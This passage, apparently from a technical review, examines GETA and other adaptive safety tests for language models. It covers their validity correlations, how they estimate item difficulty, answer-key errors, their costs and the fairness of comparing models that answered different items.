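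One generated bias item quoted an incomplete sentence about a hospital patient and asked which of two sets of words fitted better. One set mentioned immigrants, and the safe response was to choose neither. The program put the item's difficulty at 1.80. GPT-4, with an estimated θ of 1.13, made a choice every time, while Mistral 7B, at 2.42, declined every time.

### What GETA found

GETA and the fixed items sometimes ranked the models very differently. Jiang and colleagues rescaled the results so that the safest of the eight models scored 1 and the least safe scored 0. On social bias, Llama 2 7B scored 0 with the fixed items and 1 with GETA. They also examined the two Llama models' responses and found that about 40% of the smaller model's were biased, compared with 81% of the larger one's. They suggest that the larger model follows instructions too readily, so it makes a choice whenever a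 prompt demands one.

Every bias item in the study offers two options, and choosing either counts as biased. A model can therefore score well on the generated items by refusing them all, as it can on refusal benchmarks, which could partly explain Llama 2 7B's high rank.

GETA separated GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral Medium and Llama 2 70B on bias, while the fixed items of older tests gave them nearly the same score. Jiang and colleagues also tried GPTFuzzer and SAP, two tools that generate attacks automatically. These drove almost every model's score to zero, because they search for prompts that succeed and don't adjust to the model's level. Such tools replace a ceiling effect with a floor effect, because their items are too hard to separate the models.

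The researchers tested GETA's validity by correlating its results with those from two public safety leaderboards, new items, and datasets with different formats. They report correlations on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently calculated as (r + 1)/2, since this formula reproduces the figures that can be checked from their published scores. On that scale, 0.5 would mean no correlation. The table shows the results converted back to ordinary correlations and includes versions of GETA with one or more parts changed.

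| Version | Leaderboards | New items | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Generator not retrained during the test | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fixed items instead of generated ones | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Maximum likelihood instead of the estimation networks | −0.14 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fixed items and maximum likelihood | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Most of GETA's advantage comes from how it estimates θ and the item parameters, not from the generated items. With the estimation networks, switching from fixed to generated items raised the correlation with the leaderboards only from 0.73 to 0.78 and lowered the correlation with other datasets from 0.67 to 0.59. Retraining the generator made almost no difference except on the leaderboards. With maximum likelihood estimation, generated items gave much worse results than fixed ones, probably because each new item had only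 eight responses and nothing constrained its estimates.

The best figure in the top row, 0.89, comes from the least independent check. GETA's own generator wrote the "new items", and other language models then paraphrased them. If the generator's items cover only a narrow range of bias, the test and this check have the same limitation.

Eight models are also too few for firm conclusions. On social bias alone, GETA's correlation with the leaderboards was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.98. An adaptive test with fixed items had a correlation of −0.18. When Jiang and colleagues left out Llama 2 70B and Orca 2, GETA's correlation fell to 0.58 and the fixed-item test's rose to 0.55, so nearly all of GETA's advantage in this comparison depended on those two models.

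### How hard is a new item?

An item bank has difficulty estimates from an earlier cohort, but a generated item has none until models respond to it. GETA estimates its difficulty from a single pass or fail by each of eight models. Suppose the models' trait levels are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and we know them exactly. For an item with a = 1.5, the standard error of the difficulty is about 0.55 in the middle of the scale and about 1.5 at b = 3. GETA treats an error of more than 0.5 as a miss, so many items counted as misses may have the intended difficulty but a poor estimate of it. Training on them can teach the generator incorrect difficulties, particularly at the extremes.

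Selecting items by their estimated difficulty adds a bias. Suppose a batch has true difficulties with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimates have a standard error of 0.55. Items with an estimated difficulty of 2.5 then have a true difficulty of about 1.95 on average. If the program gives these items to a model as a match for θ = 2.5, it will overestimate the model's safety by about half a unit. A prior on difficulty can correct this, but only if it describes the generated batch accurately.

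Errors in the answer key are harder to correct. For ethics items, Jiang and colleagues used trained classifiers to determine the right answer. On difficult test cases, the classifiers were correct 66% of the time for commonsense morality, 80% for justice and 88% for virtue. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong, so the item looks hard. A generator that learns to write hard items may therefore partly be learning to write items that the classifier gets wrong. One warning sign is negative discrimination, meaning that better models fail the item more often than weaker ones. *Position* describes a reading-test item with negative discrimination that turned out to be an annotation error.

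GETA also needs more responses than its short tests suggest. Each model's result is based on about 150 items, but GETA generates 100 new items for each of eight models in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 in total. Every model answers every item, so a run involves 64,000 model-item pairs, compared with 40,000 when the eight models answer the 5,000 fixed items on one kind of value. The benefit of generating new items is that they can't have leaked into training data before the test.

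Since GETA, researchers have developed adaptive item selection and item generation separately. Spagliardi and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and Li and colleagues select items adaptively from fixed banks. Romero and colleagues' battery uses items generated for each level of a propensity, but they were written before the test. It is unclear how well GETA's approach would work on current models. The models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and its generator could write at most 64 tokens per item, or about 50 words, which is enough for a question about a stereotype but not for a long task in which an agent has something to gain from deception.

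### What adaptive tests cost

In a well-matched adaptive test, every model gives a safe response about half the time. The pass rates are then almost useless for comparing models, and the comparison depends entirely on the difficulties of the items they received. If the evaluator overestimates the difficulty of one model's items by half a unit, that model's estimated θ will be about half a unit too high. On a fixed test, the same mistake would affect all models alike and leave their order unchanged.

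*TestAgent* (2025), a paper on adaptive tests for people, notes that giving test-takers different questions raises fairness concerns. A developer whose model just misses a release cut-off could reasonably object that a competitor's model answered different questions. In ATLAS, two models typically shared only 11% to 23% of their items. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend using a fixed subset of items where comparability matters most. On AIR-Bench, the best fixed subset of six items reached 0.89 agreement, compared with 0.91 for the adaptive test.

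Fixed items also help with audits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether online services still run the models they claim to, by giving 16 services 500 preselected items and comparing the responses with earlier ones. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An adaptive test that gives a model different items each time doesn't collect the responses needed for this check.

Adaptive tests depend heavily on calibration because they select items with high estimated discrimination, including those whose estimates are too high by chance. ATLAS reduces this problem by choosing at random among the five most informative items, but its errors could still be larger than its stopping rule implied. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the average difference from the full-bank estimate was 0.157 on HellaSwag, another commonsense test, whereas errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 should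 average about 0.08 in size. Some of this difference may come from using different estimators for the short and full tests.

Li and colleagues also checked whether calibration carries over to newer models. They calibrated ARC, a set of science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. At the same threshold, the average error was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. This loss of accuracy is moderate for a capability test, but it could be larger for a safety test whose prompts developers have since trained against.

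The rules for cleaning an item bank can also work against safety testing. ATLAS drops items that more than 95% of models pass, but a safety bank needs such items for screening. An adaptive test will also give all the safest models the same few hardest items, so those items are the most likely to leak.

Adaptive tests can also choose items badly after the first few responses, when the estimate of θ can be extreme. After one safe response, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Even a finite but extreme estimate can lead to a poor choice, because the information from a discriminating item falls quickly as θ moves away from b. Consider a strong item with a = 2 and b = 1, and a weak one with a = 0.5 and b = 0. If the current estimate is 6, the weak item appears about 60 times as informative as the strong one. If the model's true θ is 1, the strong item is actually 17 times as informative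 as the weak one.

Spagliardi and colleagues limit this problem by using a prior and capping each step of the calculation at one unit. Li and colleagues use Warm's method for estimates from the full item bank but find it unstable early in a test, so during the test they use the mean of the Bayesian posterior distribution instead. Both approaches keep early estimates near the middle of the scale.
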